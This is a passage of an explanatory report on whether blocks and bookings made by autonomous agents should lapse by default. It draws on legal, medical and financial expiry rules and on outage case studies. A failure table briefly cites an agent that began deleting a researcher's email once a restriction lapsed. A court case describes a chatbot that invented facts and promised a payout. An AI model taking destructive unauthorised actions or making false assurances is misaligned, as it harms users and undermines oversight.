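The Supreme Court applied this strictly in *Granny Goose Foods v. Teamsters* (1974). A California court had temporarily barred a truck drivers' union from striking, and the case then moved to federal court. The union asked the federal judge to dissolve the order. The judge refused, but no hearing was held on a longer injunction. When the union went on strike about six months later, the judge held it in contempt. The Supreme Court ruled that the order had expired long before the strike. The judge's refusal to dissolve the order had not extended it, and the employers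 should have asked for an injunction if they wanted one.

The company also has to provide security, usually a bond, to compensate the engineer if the order turns out to be wrong. An expiry date ends the restriction but doesn't repay what the engineer lost in the first two weeks. A software agent has no money of its own, but its operator could promise to compensate any supplier the agent blocks by mistake. The operator would then have a reason to review blocks before they expire.

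### Police detention in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales can hold a suspect without charge for a limited time, which normally starts when the suspect arrives at the police station. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, each later decision on whether to keep holding the suspect goes to someone more senior or more independent. The table shows the usual limits, but terrorism suspects can be held for longer.

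| Time in detention | Who can let it continue |
|---|---|
| After about 6 hours, then every 9 | An inspector not directly involved in the investigation |
| 24 hours | A superintendent, for more serious offenses |
| 36 hours | A magistrates' court, for up to 36 hours at a time |
| 96 hours | Nobody; the police must charge or release the suspect |

The superintendent can extend detention beyond 24 hours only with reasonable grounds to believe that detention is necessary to secure evidence and that officers are investigating without delay. To hold the suspect beyond 36 hours, the police have to argue for it in court, where the suspect can have a lawyer. As with the restraining order, the side that wants the restriction to continue has to justify it.

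When the time limit forces the police to release a suspect, the Act also bars them from arresting that person again for the same offense unless they have a warrant, new evidence, or a new analysis of old evidence that they could not reasonably have made earlier. A similar rule would stop the security agent from blocking the supplier again over the same backup traffic as soon as its first block expires.

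Parliament had less success with a time limit on bail. Police can release a suspect on conditions, such as staying away from a witness, while they continue to investigate. Some people had spent more than a year on bail without a charge, so in 2017 Parliament set an initial limit of 28 days. Many forces responded by releasing suspects "under investigation" instead, which has no time limit and no conditions. Suspects could still wait months or years for a decision, and in some domestic abuse cases no bail condition kept the suspect away from the person who had reported the abuse. Parliament lengthened the first bail period to three months in 2022.

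### Payments on hold

A British bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime could commit an offense by making it. To protect itself, the bank can report its suspicion to the National Crime Agency, ask for consent, and hold the payment while it waits. If the agency does not refuse within seven working days, the law treats that as consent.

For example, if the bank asks on a Monday and has heard nothing by the end of Wednesday the following week, it can make the payment on Thursday. If the agency refuses, the payment stays on hold for another 31 days, during which investigators can ask a court to freeze the money. A court can extend the hold by up to 31 days at a time, for at most 186 more days. When the hold ends, the payment can go ahead unless a separate court order prevents it.

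The agency's silence is as ambiguous as an analyst's, but Parliament chose to let the money go, even though a criminal may move it abroad the same day. One reason to accept this risk is that the customer often cannot object, because telling them about the report can be a crime and they may know only that a payment is late. An expiry date works without a complaint, so it helps even a customer who does not know there is a decision to appeal.

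However, consent removes only the bank's risk of prosecution. A cautious bank may still decline the payment or close the account, and the seven-day limit does not apply to that decision.

### Five-minute trading pauses

US stock exchanges use software to stop trading in a share whose price moves too fast. For most of the day, the limit for large companies' shares is 5 percent above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes, and no person has to confirm the pause.

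The exchange then reopens trading with an auction that matches buy and sell orders at a single price. If the auction doesn't produce a price within the allowed range, the pause continues for another five minutes.

The way trading resumes after a pause was a weak point on August 24, 2015, when US share prices fell sharply at the opening. Exchanges imposed 1,278 pauses on 471 shares and funds that day, an average of 2.7 each. Some securities reopened at a poor price, hit the limit and paused again. Afterward, exchanges kept the five-minute pause but improved how it ends. They stopped other markets from resuming before the listing exchange had held its auction, and widened the auction's price range with each extension.

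A five-minute trading pause can be enough because traders submit new orders during it, and the exchange uses those orders to set a price. But a manufacturer that blocks a supplier for 24 hours learns nothing in that time unless someone calls the supplier or examines the rejected traffic.

### Requiring a person instead of a deadline

European Union law mostly handles automated decisions about people's accounts differently, by requiring a person to make the decision or review it.

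The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. A platform's software may monitor a courier, but a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end the courier's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the courier asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write these rules into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform.

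The Digital Services Act (2022) lets online services such as social networks and marketplaces use software to suspend users without prior human review. The service has to give reasons, disclose any use of automation and, where relevant, state how long the suspension lasts. On most larger platforms, the user then has at least six months to complain for free, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. The user can also take the dispute to an independent body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

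Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is broader. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorizes or the person has explicitly agreed to. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene.

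These laws differ from the expiry rules mainly in what happens when the restricted person does nothing.

| Rule | Who imposes the restriction | If the restricted person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US restraining order | A judge who has heard one side | Ends within 14 days unless the judge extends or replaces it |
| Police detention | Police officers | Ends after 24 hours unless a superintendent extends it |
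| British payment hold | The bank | Ends after seven working days unless the agency refuses consent |
| Platform Work Directive | A person at the platform | Continues |
| Digital Services Act | Software or a person | Usually continues for as long as the platform has set |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software, if an exception applies | Continues |

The Digital Services Act requires some suspensions to be temporary. If a user frequently posts obviously illegal content, the platform has to give a warning and then suspend the user "for a reasonable period of time". The law does not specify a number of days.

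Suppose a delivery platform's software flags a courier on a Friday night because a selfie does not match the photo on file. If a person has to decide first, the courier keeps working until someone reviews the case. If software can suspend the account for 48 hours, a courier whose selfie was badly lit loses a weekend's pay, but a thief using a stolen account has to stop at once. Which is better depends on how often the software is right and what each mistake costs. If a thief would do $30 of damage an hour and a wrongful suspension costs the courier $15 an hour, suspending first does less harm on average when more than a third of flags are correct. The directive requires a human decision and has no express exception for short suspensions, so it leaves little room for this calculation.

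A human decision protects the courier only if the person making it actually considers the case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but the court was not convinced that their involvement had been much more than symbolic. It therefore treated the decisions as automated under Article 22.

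### Restraint orders in US hospitals

Hospitals also have to restrict people quickly. eCFR's *Condition of participation*, the federal rule on patients' rights, covers seclusion in a locked room and restraints such as straps. When a patient's violent or self-destructive behavior puts someone in immediate danger, each order for restraint or seclusion has a maximum term that depends on the patient's age. A doctor or another authorized practitioner can renew the order for up to 24 hours in total.

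| Patient's age | Longest order | Renewals needed for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or older | 4 hours | 5 |
| 9 to 17 | 2 hours | 11 |
| Under 9 | 1 hour | 23 |

If staff restrain an adult at 8 p.m., a doctor, another practitioner or a specially trained nurse must see the patient in person by 9 p.m. The order ends at midnight unless someone renews it. Before each order ends, a nurse usually calls the doctor, reports the latest assessment and asks for a renewal, which the doctor can grant without coming to the ward. At 8 p.m. the next day, a doctor or another authorized practitioner must examine the patient before writing a new order. A restrained adult could therefore go through five renewals without seeing a doctor, although staff have to monitor the patient throughout.

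The rule also requires staff to end a restraint at the earliest possible time, even if the order has three hours left. Doctors may not write standing orders that let staff restrain a patient whenever they think it necessary. With such an order, nurses could start a new restraint each time the old one ended, and the four-hour limit would have little effect.

For nonviolent patients, such as a confused patient who might pull out a breathing tube, each hospital sets its own policy for renewing restraint orders. This gives staff more flexibility but leaves these patients without the fixed federal time limit.

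### Catheters that stay too long

Researchers have tested expiring orders more thoroughly for urinary catheters, the tubes that drain a patient's bladder. Some doctors have called a catheter a "one-point restraint" because it makes it harder for patients to get out of bed. The catheter can also cause infections, and the risk rises the longer it stays in.

Meddings (2013) describes four steps that usually have to happen before a catheter comes out. A doctor has to notice the catheter, realize the patient no longer needs it and write an order to remove it, and a nurse has to carry out the order. If any step fails, the catheter stays in. A reminder helps with the first two steps. A *stop order* prompts staff to remove the catheter after a set time, or once the patient no longer meets the criteria for having one.

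A randomized trial at three hospitals in Ontario, published in 2008, compared stop orders with usual care in 692 patients whose catheters had been in place for 48 hours or less. The stop orders were written in advance and called for removing the catheter if the patient did not meet specified criteria for keeping it, rather than after a set time.

| Result | Stop orders compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval |
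|---|---|---|
| Days of inappropriate catheter use | 1.69 fewer | 1.23 to 2.15 fewer |
| Total days of catheter use | 1.34 fewer | 0.64 to 2.05 fewer |
| Patients with a urinary infection | 19.0% against 20.2% | 34% lower to 33% higher risk |
| Patients who needed a new catheter | 8.6% against 7.0% | 28% lower to 111% higher risk |

Stop orders clearly shortened catheter use. The trial did not show that they prevented infections, but it was too small to rule out a large increase or decrease. It was also too small to rule out a doubling of the risk that a patient would need a new catheter.

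The pooled evidence on infections is more favorable. *Systematic review and meta-analysis* (2010), which combined 14 studies of reminders and stop orders, found 52 percent fewer infections per day of catheter use and no clear difference in how often patients needed a new catheter. But most of these studies compare a hospital before and after a change, so other improvements made at the same time may explain part of the result. For example, one US medical center cut its infection rate by about 80 percent between 2011 and 2015, but expiring orders were part of a program that also included training, electronic tracking and alerts.

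The Ontario design suggests a way to end a security agent's blocks without relying only on a timer. The manufacturer could write criteria in advance for keeping a block, such as new signs of an intrusion within the past day. The technician who notices that stock updates are failing could then lift any block that no longer meets them, without waiting for the analyst.

A much larger trial tested a real timer. Some patients received catheter orders that expired after 48 hours unless staff acted, while others received orders with no end date, according to the trial's public registry entry, *Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Catheter Associated Urinary Tract Infections* (2021). Syfrah (2024), a website that republishes the entry, lists 79,369 patients at eight New York hospitals. Clinicians treating the first group also saw an alert about the expiry, so the trial tested the timer and the alert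 together. It excluded patients with long-term catheters or catheters that urologists had placed. The trial ended on April 4, 2023, but the entry had no results when it was last revised in June 2024.

The hospitals made expiry the rule the day after the trial ended, according to *Executing Strategic Change*, an account by NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital group that ran the trial. New orders now last two days for short-term catheters and three days for long-term ones, which previously had no limit. An expired order doesn't remove a catheter, so the system also notifies nurses when an order has expired or when a patient has a catheter without a valid order.

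Early figures from the group's Columbia hospital showed no improvement in catheter infections. The ratio of actual to predicted infections was 1.03 for January to October 2023, compared with 1.02 for the same months of 2022 and a target of 0.69. But this comparison is a poor test of expiry, because some patients already had expiring orders during the trial, and the hospital also changed other procedures in 2023.

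### Antibiotics that stop by mistake

If a catheter order ends too soon, a nurse can usually insert a new catheter. Ending antibiotics too soon is riskier, because a patient who misses doses may get sicker before anyone notices. Hospitals still use automatic stop orders for antibiotics, since unnecessary treatment has side effects and encourages resistant bacteria.

*Impact of Removal of Automatic 7-Day Stop Orders for Inpatient Antimicrobials* (2020) reports what happened when three academic hospitals stopped ending antimicrobial orders automatically after seven days. Researchers reviewed the records of 150 patients from the period with stop orders and 150 from the period without them. Nine patients (6 percent) in the first group missed a total of 17 days of treatment by mistake, compared with none in the second. Staff had a dashboard for finding missed doses during the first period, so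 the rate might have been higher without it.

In return, the hospitals had used somewhat fewer antibiotics while the limit was in place. Use rose by about 6 percent after they removed it, from 644.5 to 686.2 days of treatment per 1,000 patient days. Part of that increase may have come from an existing trend, since a more careful analysis found no statistically significant jump in the month after the change.

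A four-day limit did better in *Impact of Four-Day Automatic-Stop Orders on the Duration of Antibiotic Treatment* (Oliver, Quinn and colleagues, 2025). At one Illinois hospital, median treatment fell from 6.2 to 5 days, with no significant difference in length of hospital stay. The policy excluded meningitis, bloodstream infections and other conditions for which a gap in treatment could be especially dangerous. The researchers raised no safety concerns, but they compared only 362 patients and did not report missed doses.

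*Stop in Time*, a review of antibiotic use in newborns, describes a hospital unit where antibiotics started on admission ended automatically, without an alert, unless a doctor wrote a new order. The unit saw no increase in adverse events. The policy depended on the fact that infections are uncommon in the first days of life, so most of the babies did not need more antibiotics. If most of them had been infected, ending treatment without an alert would have been much more dangerous.

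Other stop orders changed little. ContagionLive reports a study of pneumonia patients in which the median treatment lasted 4.4 days before a hospital introduced default stop dates and 4.5 days afterward. In *Implementation of an Automatic 36-hour Stop Order on Empiric Meropenem Usage*, Parker, Schneider and colleagues found no significant change in the use of a powerful antibiotic. However, the new stop order was optional rather than a default, and doctors used it in only 23.3 percent of admissions.

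Public Health Ontario warns that stop orders can also make treatment longer. A doctor who does not know the patient may reorder the whole course without checking whether it is still needed. Switching a patient from an intravenous drug to a tablet may also restart the count of days, so the agency suggests considering a three-day limit for reordered drugs. One children's hospital tried to prevent treatment from ending too early by sending pharmacists a report of treatments that had ended. Its antibiotic specialists asked for a new order if the end date differed from what the doctor had intended.

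### From patients to automated restrictions

The catheter trial is good evidence that a restriction lasts longer than necessary when ending it requires a new decision by a busy person. The antibiotic study shows that a protection with an end date sometimes lapses by mistake, even when staff are watching for it. Both findings plausibly apply to a security agent, since the analyst who reviews its blocks is busy too. A block on a supplier may be an unnecessary restriction, like a catheter left in too long, or a needed protection, like the antibiotic, and the analyst may not know which until someone investigates whether the alarm was real.

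Making automated blocks expire is unlikely to have effects of the same size as hospital stop orders. Nurses see a patient several times a day and can notice an unnecessary catheter or a missing drug, while a courier with a suspended account may have nobody to ask. Doctors also usually have some reason to insert a catheter, whereas an automated block may be wrong from the start, and one software error can block thousands of people in a night. An intruder, unlike bacteria, can also learn when a block will end.

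No hospital study measures how often a machine's restrictions are wrong or how often attackers return after a restriction ends. A company could find out by copying the New York trial. It could randomly set half of its agent's low-risk blocks to expire after 48 hours, leave the other half in force until someone removes them, and compare how many days each group kept out legitimate users and how many attacks followed.

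## Can a commitment made by an autonomous system be allowed to lapse?

The end of a commitment, unlike the end of a restriction, can hurt the other party, who may have relied on the commitment without knowing it would expire.

### What an easy exit costs

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up their freedom to back out. One of his examples was a company's legal capacity to be sued, which helps it borrow because few people would lend money to a company they couldn't take to court. A buyer that can let any order expire has kept its freedom to back out, so its suppliers will take its orders less seriously.

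Take a trucking company, or carrier, with a booking worth $2,000. It has to spend $600 in advance to reserve a driver, which it loses if the trip falls through. If the trip goes ahead, it makes a profit of $400. When the customer confirms with probability $p$, reserving the driver early pays off on average only if

$$400p > 600(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.6$$

The carrier reserves a driver at once for a customer that confirms nine bookings in ten, but waits for confirmation from one that confirms only half. The driver may take other work in the meantime, so the second customer can end up without a truck even for a booking it meant to keep.

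The right to let a booking lapse is also worth money. Suppose a customer books a trip for $2,000, and tomorrow the price will be either $1,800 or $2,200, with equal probability. If the booking is firm, the customer pays $2,000. If it can lapse, the customer keeps it when the price rises and rebooks when the price falls, paying $1,900 on average. The $100 saving comes from the carrier, which loses the $2,000 booking when the trip would sell for only $1,800. Customers who simply forget to confirm aren't exploiting anyone, but the carrier can't distinguish them from customers who found a better offer.

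### Offers, options and ratification

Contract law uses both defaults. A contract stays in force until the parties perform it or something else ends it, but an offer lapses if nobody accepts it by its deadline, or within a reasonable time if it has none. In an 1866 English case, an investor applied for shares in a hotel company in June and the company accepted in November. The court held that this was too late, so the investor did not have to take the shares.

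A stated deadline limits how long the other side has to accept, but it does not necessarily keep the offer open until then. In *Dickinson v Dodds* (1876), a seller offered a property on a Wednesday, promised to leave the offer open until Friday morning, and sold to someone else on Thursday. The first buyer lost in court because he had given nothing in return for the promise. A buyer who wants certainty can pay for an *option*, a contract that keeps an offer open for a set time. Some laws enforce such promises even without payment. In the United States, for example, a merchant who promises in a signed document to keep an offer for goods open can be held to it for up to three months.

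Agency law comes closer to the case of a machine that acts before anyone has approved. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. If an employee without authority to book trucks books one anyway, the booking does not bind the employer unless the employer *ratifies* it, that is, approves it afterward. This is a "confirm or it does not bind" rule. To ratify the booking, the employer has to know the important facts and accept the whole deal. Under modern American law, the employer also can't ratify it once the carrier has withdrawn.

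But if the employer learns of the booking, says nothing and loads its goods onto the truck, a court will probably treat that as approval.

*Apparent authority* overrides the rule. It exists when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. If an employer has paid for the last 30 trucks an employee booked, it can't refuse to pay for the 31st by revealing that it secretly withdrew permission last week. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on customer-service chatbots, applies the same distinction to software. A chatbot's scripts set its actual authority, but its apparent authority, which is what matters to a customer, depends on what the business led customers to believe it could do. *Agentic AI Part II*, an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, predicts that similar questions will decide when a shopper's own AI agent binds the shopper.

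### Contracts made by machines

Ratification is hard to apply to software because the law mostly treats a program as a tool. When an employee places an order without authority, it becomes the employer's act only if the employer adopts it. An order placed by the employer's software is normally the employer's own act from the start, so there is nothing to ratify.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 takes this approach in the United States. Forty-nine states have adopted it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Under the Act, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* puts it. If a company's computer orders parts when stock runs low, the order counts as the company's.

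The Act lets people cancel some mistaken transactions, but it does not extend that right to mistakes made by software. A person who types 100 instead of 10 while dealing with a company's software can cancel if the software offered no chance to correct the error. The person must report the mistake promptly and return anything received, without having benefited from it. When the software itself makes the mistake, its owner usually has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is much less forgiving. So if the manufacturer's purchasing agent orders 1,000 pumps instead of 100, the manufacturer cannot cancel merely because no human reviewed the order.

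In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that countries can copy into their own law. Under it, contracts do not need human review to be valid. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated action to someone. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide to the text (2025) starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces.

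Article 8, an optional provision, softens this. The other party can't rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A seller would have trouble relying on an order at $50,000 each for pumps that sell for $50, but could rely on a normal order that the buyer merely regrets.

The Model Law also allows a confirmation window. It prevents a court from rejecting a contract *solely* because no human took part, but according to the UNCITRAL guide, a contract can still require a human to perform a particular step. A buyer and a carrier can therefore agree that bookings by the buyer's agent count only once a person confirms them. A timer the buyer sets in its own software without telling the carrier is not such an agreement.

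Countries have to enact the Model Law before it has any force. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* that the European Commission was considering whether to build on the Model Law or to issue recommendations and voluntary contract terms. Businesses may not have to wait. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted terms that companies could put in their own agreements.

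### Promises that courts have had to judge

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. The answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt flew at full price, and the airline refused a refund.

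In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

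The tribunal compensated Moffatt for relying on the chatbot's promise, but did not enforce the promise as a contract. It found *negligent misrepresentation*, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Although the decision doesn't bind other courts, it suggests that a company should put "provisional until confirmed" in the booking itself, not on a linked page of terms.

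Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm took a similar view in 2026. It held two doctors responsible for their website chatbot's false claims about their qualifications, though it allowed an appeal (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026). In California, a 2025 law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

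A Chinese court reached the opposite result in January 2026. A user surnamed Liang had caught a chatbot inventing a university campus. The chatbot insisted it was right, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to City News Service's *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000. Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court ruled that an AI system can't make legally binding expressions of intent by itself. According to Sixth Tone, the court also found that the developer had not authorized the system to express intent on its behalf.

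Taken alone, the first reason could invalidate every automated order. The second probably limits this effect, because a company that connects an agent to its purchasing account has authorized it to place orders. The cases also differ in how reasonable it was to believe the chatbot. An airline passenger has good reason to trust the airline's chatbot about fares, but someone arguing with a chatbot over a nonexistent campus has little reason to think it can pay out 100,000 yuan.

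The most prominent American ruling on AI agents so far concerns computer access. Amazon had obtained a court order barring Perplexity's shopping assistant from its customers' accounts, and a federal appeals court lifted it in August 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, under anti-hacking law, the court considered the user to have accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The ruling was preliminary, depended on how this assistant sends its requests, and left contract claims open. It still fits the view of an agent as its user's tool, which would make the user responsible for a forgotten order.

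### Commitments designed to be dropped

Stock markets have long offered both defaults for orders. A *day order* ends when the market closes, and a *good-till-canceled order* stays until it is filled or canceled. In February 2016 the New York Stock Exchange stopped accepting good-till-canceled orders. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2015), the exchange wanted fewer and simpler order types. It also wanted the brokerage firm that entered an order to be responsible for monitoring whether the customer was getting the best available deal, instead of leaving the order at the exchange until it was filled.

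In its earlier rules, the exchange had instead told firms to ask customers for good-till-canceled orders wherever possible, rather than repeating the same order every morning. Software has presumably made that repetition easy. Many brokers still offer good-till-canceled orders, but keep them in their own systems and cancel them after a few months. The order now stays with a firm that knows the customer and can send a reminder.

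An unfilled order is safe to drop because it is still only an offer. Cancel-on-disconnect also depends on this. Once somebody trades against the order, the investor owns the shares and an expiry date cannot reverse the purchase.

Payment cards split a commitment into two steps. When a guest checks in, a hotel may ask the guest's bank to set aside $300 without paying it out. This *authorization hold* assures the hotel that the money is there. If the hotel doesn't claim the money in time, the hold ends and the guest can spend it again. The limit depends on the card network and the type of business, and is often about a week for a shop and up to a month for a hotel. A shop that ships its goods after the hold expires risks having the bank refuse the payment.

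US rules let airlines choose whether a reservation lapses or persists by default. If the flight is at least a week away, the airline must either hold the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel within 24 hours without a penalty. A traveler who does nothing has no ticket under the first option but has one under the second. The one-week condition gives the airline time to sell the seat to someone else.

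Cooling-off periods work like the second option. A consumer in the European Union who buys something online can usually withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason, but the purchase stands if the consumer does nothing. If the seller fails to mention this right, the consumer can have up to 12 more months to withdraw. The law excludes goods made to order and the transport of goods on a specific date, because the seller may not find another buyer in time. Businesses don't have this right, so they have to write their own exit into the contract.

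### A truck in ten days

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent books a truck at 10 a.m. on a Monday for a pickup ten days later, with the same $2,000 price and the same costs as before. Under the manufacturer's rules, the booking ends unless a person confirms it within 24 hours, and nobody responds.

In the first version, the booking states that it lapses at 10 a.m. on Tuesday unless a person confirms it. The carrier records it as tentative and doesn't reserve a driver. If the booking lapses, the carrier still has nine days to fill the truck. At worst, it turned away another customer on Monday, finds no replacement, and loses $400 in profit. If this happens after one lapse in ten, each lapse costs the carrier $40 on average. If one booking in four lapses, the average cost is $10 per booking, which the carrier can add to its price along with an allowance for price swings.

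The manufacturer has no truck. If the load still has to go, the manufacturer pays Tuesday's price and risks a late delivery. Most of the cost therefore falls on the company whose employee didn't answer. If the manufacturer needs the truck, it should also pay for the hold, because an unpaid promise to keep the slot open until Tuesday may not bind the carrier, as in *Dickinson v Dodds*.

In the second version, the carrier sees an ordinary order and accepts it, which forms a contract. It spends $600 that afternoon to reserve a driver. When the timer runs out on Tuesday, the manufacturer's software might send a cancellation. The carrier must then make a reasonable effort to find another load. If it finds one for $1,700 with the same running costs, the manufacturer owes it the $300 it lost.

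The software might instead delete the booking from the manufacturer's calendar and tell nobody. The truck then arrives at an empty loading dock. The carrier has lost the $600 and its $400 profit, so the manufacturer owes $1,000. Article 8 of the Model Law would not help the manufacturer, since it set the timer itself and the carrier could not have known about it.

| Arrangement | After 24 hours of silence | Carrier's loss | Manufacturer's cost |
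|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed: lapses unless confirmed | No contract | Usually nothing, at worst $400 | A new booking, if it still needs one |
| Undisclosed, with a cancellation notice | Broken contract | $300 until the manufacturer pays | $300, plus any new booking |
| Undisclosed, without a notice | Carrier still expects the load | $1,000 until the manufacturer pays | $1,000, plus any new booking |
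| Disclosed: binds unless canceled | Contract stands | Nothing | $2,000, even if it no longer needs the truck |

The carrier might never collect the money in the two undisclosed cases. Few small carriers would sue a large customer over $300, so a secret timer moves much of the cost onto the carrier, whatever the contract says. Carriers often charge a fixed fee when a customer orders a truck and doesn't use it, but the fee may not cover the whole loss.

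Disclosure works here because the window closes nine days before the pickup. If the truck had to leave at noon on Tuesday, the carrier would have to reserve a driver before it knew whether the booking would hold, and would have two hours to find another load if it lapsed. For a trip like that, the manufacturer could shorten the window to an hour or have a person approve the booking before the agent sends it.

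Even with plenty of notice, the manufacturer can't let bookings lapse too often. The carrier can track the share that the manufacturer confirms, and if it falls below 60 percent, the carrier has no reason to reserve a driver until a person has confirmed the booking.

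## What goes wrong under each default?

Companies have suffered much larger failures than a truck sent to an empty loading dock, either because a protection expired without anyone noticing or because something they had forgotten about kept running.

| Default | Failure | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A protection ends unnoticed | Equifax, 2017 | Attackers went undetected for 76 days |
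| Expiry | A service stops | O2, 2018 | An outage for 25 million customers |
| Expiry | Many terms end at once | Amazon's cloud, 2025 | Three more hours to restore leases after the repair |
| Expiry | A task is cut off halfway | Amazon's Redshift, 2025 | Some databases unavailable for another day |
| Expiry | An attacker waits | Password-guessing tools | Guessing continues without a lockout |
| Expiry, unintended | A restriction disappears early | OpenClaw, 2026 | An agent started deleting a researcher's email |
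| Persistence | Forgotten code stays live | Knight Capital, 2012 | A loss of more than $460 million |
| Persistence | Temporary switches outlive their purpose | Uber, 2017–2019 | 1,381 switches to clean up |
| Persistence | Access outlasts its owner | A US state government, reported in 2024 | An intruder used a former employee's account |

The table has more rows for expiry, but this doesn't show that expiry is the more dangerous default, because its failures are easier to trace. An expiry happens at a known moment and often stops something, while a forgotten rule can do a little harm every day for years without anyone recording an incident.

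### How Equifax stopped inspecting its traffic

Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of an attack, but it needed a valid certificate to inspect encrypted traffic. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress, found that this certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach. Nobody had replaced it, so encrypted traffic passed through uninspected.

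In May 2017, attackers entered through a website where people dispute errors in their credit reports. They ran about 9,000 database queries and removed the results in small portions over encrypted connections. On July 29, an administrator doing routine checks replaced the certificate, which restarted the inspection. The administrator soon noticed signs of an intrusion. By then the attackers had reached the personal data of at least 145.5 million people in the United States.

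An expired website certificate fails closed, but Equifax's inspection device failed open and let encrypted traffic through uninspected. If it had stopped all encrypted traffic, Equifax would probably have lost the website for a few hours in 2016 and renewed the certificate that day. The 2 a.m. block on a supplier has the same problem, because nothing visible happens at the manufacturer when the block ends. Staff at hospitals that ended antibiotics automatically looked for missed doses, but apparently nobody at Equifax was checking that inspections were still happening.

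The attackers got in through a known software flaw, not through the expired certificate. Equifax had sent a warning about the flaw, but its recipient list was out of date, so the people responsible for the fix never received it. The breach also involved a failure of persistence, because the old list stayed in use until someone corrected it. These details come mainly from Equifax and its consultant, and GAO did not test the company's security itself.

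### Services that stop

At 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018, the British mobile network O2 lost its data services because a certificate had expired in software from its supplier, Ericsson. Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019), the regulator's decision on the case, explains that the certificate was hardcoded, meaning it was part of the program itself. Nobody had told O2 about it. Engineers needed about 12 hours to find a fix, and the outage lasted almost 23 hours.

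The outage affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. ITPro's *O2 outage* gives 32 million, which probably includes customers of smaller companies that use O2's network. Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps. O2's tests of new software were robust but not designed to find this kind of fault. Software with a hidden end date works normally until that date, so testers won't find the problem unless they set the clock forward.

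An expiry date is easier to forget when it is years away. Sectigo (2026), a company that sells certificates, lists an outage of Google's Chromecast devices that occurred when a certificate from 2015 expired after ten years. The people who chose that date may well have moved to other jobs by then. Short certificate lifetimes reduce this risk because owners have to automate renewal, though the automation can also fail.

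Smaller outages still happen regularly. On July 27, 2026, an expired certificate interrupted a Lucidworks service that collects data on how people use the software company's search tools. Renewing the certificate restored the service, but data sent during the 65-minute interruption "are not recoverable," according to Lucidworks' *SaaS Platform User Interface and Signals Beacon Disruption* (2026).

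Expired certificates are such a familiar cause of outages that people suspect them quickly. When Microsoft's email service had problems on August 31, 2026, Born (2026) cited error messages in *EX1464935* and blamed a forgotten certificate renewal. Microsoft blamed a core authentication configuration, according to Inside IT's *Weltweite Störung bei Microsoft-Diensten* (2026). That could include a certificate, but Microsoft's description doesn't confirm it.

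### Many leases at once

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out computing power on many physical servers. Its management programs hold a lease on each server and renew it by checking the server's state every few minutes. Late on October 19, 2025, a fault in AWS's domain name system made one of its databases unreachable. The checks depended on that database, so they failed, and the leases timed out over the next two and a half hours even though neither the management programs nor the servers had crashed.

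AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that after engineers repaired the original fault at 2:25 a.m., the management programs tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that each renewal timed out and put another attempt in the queue, so the system made no progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited new work and restarted some of the machines, but it took them until 5:28 a.m. to restore all the leases.

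Servers that were already running kept running after their leases expired, but customers could not start new ones. This partial lapse state removed the right to make changes but left existing work alone. The damage would have been far worse if an expired lease had shut down its server.

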